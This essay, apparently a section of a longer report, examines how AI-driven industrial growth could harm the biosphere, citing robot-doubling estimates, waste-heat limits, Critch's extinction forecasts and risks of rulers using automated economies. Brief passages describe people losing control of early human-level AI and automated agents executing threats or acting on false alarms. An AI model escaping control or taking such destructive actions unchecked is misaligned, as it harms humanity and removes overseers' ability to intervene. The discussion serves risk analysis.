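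They estimate the initial speed in two ways. US manufacturers produce about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment they own, so if factories made only more factories, their number would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories for the robots would lengthen that to about a year. An appendix gives a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

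Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to grow faster as robots get cheaper to make. They think the number would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three six months each and the seventh three months, there would be a hundred times as many robots in under five years. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks.

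They call this a rough research note, and it assumes a lot: that AI can do all the thinking, that robots can match the best manual workers, that materials won't run short, and that people won't decide to stop. The comparison with animals is especially weak because robots, unlike fruit flies, need industry such as steelworks to reproduce.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses firmer data, from US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. He estimates that, with the production methods of 2017, output would double roughly every year if robots did all the work and the industries reinvested everything they made.

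But today's economy produces many services, such as haircuts, and few robots, so shifting production would take time. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. If it then doubled every year, a hundredfold rise would take about eleven years in total, compared with under seven if it doubled every year from the start. He thinks the later doublings would take closer to two years each in an economy that gave up fossil fuels, which would bring the total to about fifteen years.

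Fossil fuels would probably do serious damage long before waste heat did. If people burned ten times as much fossil fuel as now, they would release a decade's worth of today's carbon dioxide every year, while waste heat would still be only about 0.4 watts per square metre. Oil would run short, but coal could last much longer. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a robot economy could grow at a rate of 0.79 a year on fossil fuels, 0.50 on nuclear power and 0.45 on solar power with batteries. At those rates, the economy of a country that burned coal would be twice the size of a solar-powered rival's after two years, so rulers in an arms race would be tempted to burn it.

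*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that physical limits rule out explosive growth, because more efficient machines lead people to use more energy in total. But energy use could grow a hundredfold before waste heat warmed the planet by much more than a degree. Even then, the heat would not necessarily stop growth, because a factory can run on a planet that is 6°C warmer, so people would have to stop it themselves in time to protect the biosphere.

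A better objection is that industry's capabilities are a poor guide to how people will use it. Someone who shared the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) on a forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Binder answers that the profits would be huge, and that if one country refused, another would accept. That is a good reason to expect someone to try, but it doesn't show that they would keep going until the planet overheated.

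### An economy without people

Growth would be more dangerous if the people directing it didn't care what happened to everyone else. Andrew Critch, who described the production web, has since given the name *industrial dehumanization* to the process by which industry stops needing or serving people.

An economy that exists to build more machines needs mines, power stations and factories, but not farms, schools or hospitals. Critch expects the industries that serve people to shrink as machines take over the rest, until pollution, resource depletion or war kills everyone. The agents might be faithfully obeying people throughout, if those people accept that machines will replace humanity, an attitude Critch calls *successionism*. Some of those people may not care much about their own survival either.

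Critch puts the chance of human extinction at 85%. Of that, 35 percentage points come from people losing control of one of the first AI systems that match human abilities, and 50 come from people gradually ceding the Earth to machines afterwards. By his estimates, if humanity avoids the early disaster, it still has about a 77% chance (50/65) of dying out in the slower way, most likely by 2050.

These are Critch's personal estimates, not derived from a model. He presents the 85% as a forecast he would like people to change, not as inevitable. He also expects between 1% and 10% of humans to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they too are dead. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of AI researchers, of whom more than 1% and perhaps as many as 10% seemed to accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. AI researchers may not be typical of humanity, and those who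 tell a colleague that humanity deserves to be replaced may not be willing to help replace it.

A commenter replied to Critch's argument by saying that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power. They might not realise that extinction was approaching, or might disagree about what to do, but AI could help with both problems, and a slow decline would give them years to act. This seems right while power is spread widely. If control were concentrated, much more would depend on the views of a few people. If 5% of possible rulers were successionists, a single ruler would have a one in twenty chance of being a successionist, and nobody could outvote him.

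Wealth would also make it cheap to protect people. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months, and the other half could go to people and the places they live. Protecting land would also sacrifice little growth. If solar-powered industry left half the land alone, it could grow only half as large, a loss of one doubling, or a year or two of growth.

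But a rival could take the other half. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that after only two years, a country that reinvested everything would have twice the output of one that reinvested half. Protection therefore requires a much larger sacrifice from someone in a race than from someone with no rivals. Concentrated control could help here, because a single ruler could leave the forests standing without falling behind a rival, if he wanted to.

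Industry could also move off the Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power in space could supply about a billion times more energy than solar power on Earth. Machines in space would still have to radiate away their heat. Flat radiators at room temperature would need to be about as big as Greenland to give off 2,000 TW from both sides. An economy that could grow a hundredfold might be able to build them, but it would have to do so before its factories on the ground had done the damage. Balbi and Lingam leave open whether a civilisation could expand into space in time.

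Another commenter doubted that the slow route matters, because the technology that would let industry run without people would probably also let someone kill everybody quickly, on purpose or by accident, and that would happen first. Critch agreed that a fast cause is more likely if everyone dies within a decade, but his slow route runs until 2050. If the commenter is right, the main danger is deliberate harm, or weapons that their owners can't control.

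### Damage on purpose

Binder points out that an automated economy could make weapons without workers and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. A small state, or a small group in charge of one, could then fight on a scale that used to require a large population.

His argument is about military power, and applying it to biosphere damage requires a further inference. Still, Saddam Hussein's draining of the Mesopotamian marshes shows that a government will destroy an ecosystem to defeat its enemies. With more machinery, a ruler might do the same to a larger region, or a war between automated economies might ruin land that neither side meant to destroy. Nobody has deliberately damaged the whole biosphere, so the evidence for harm on that scale is much weaker.

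A ruler might get what he wanted just by threatening to damage the biosphere. Other governments would have good reason to doubt the threat, because he depends on the same biosphere. They would doubt it less if he had built a shelter, or had told faithful agents to carry out the threat without asking him again. Those agents could also act on a false alarm, as the automatic systems do in Critch's story about two countries.

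The likelihood of such damage depends heavily on how many people could cause it. Suppose ten people could each ruin the biosphere, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year. Over 50 years, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 39%. If only one person could do it, the chance would be about 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why giving everyone very capable agents could make deliberate harm more likely, even if it made coups less likely. Concentrating control reduces the number of people who could do this damage, but also the number who could stop someone who tried.

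### What people could undo

The three routes differ in how much evidence supports them and in whether people could recover.

| Route | Evidence | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of industrial growth | Strong for the physics and for damage at today's scale. Weak for growth fast enough to reach the heat limit soon | Partly reversible. Waste heat stops with the machines, but carbon dioxide lasts for centuries |
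| Neglect of what humans need | Weak. It rests mainly on economic reasoning, stories and personal estimates | Reversible while people still command the machines. Probably not afterwards |
| Deliberate harm or threats | Strong for regional damage. Mostly inference for the whole planet | A threat can be withdrawn. Damage may be permanent |

Extinct species would not come back, and neither would oceans that had escaped into space. Smaller losses might be reversible if people noticed them early, but fast growth would leave them little time, because an industry that doubles every year is still at half its limit a year before reaching it.

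A ruler would also need to have kept some way of feeding and sheltering people without the machines. If the power stations also ran the farms, water pumps and cooling that people needed to survive on a hotter planet, shutting them down to stop the heat would put those people's lives at risk.
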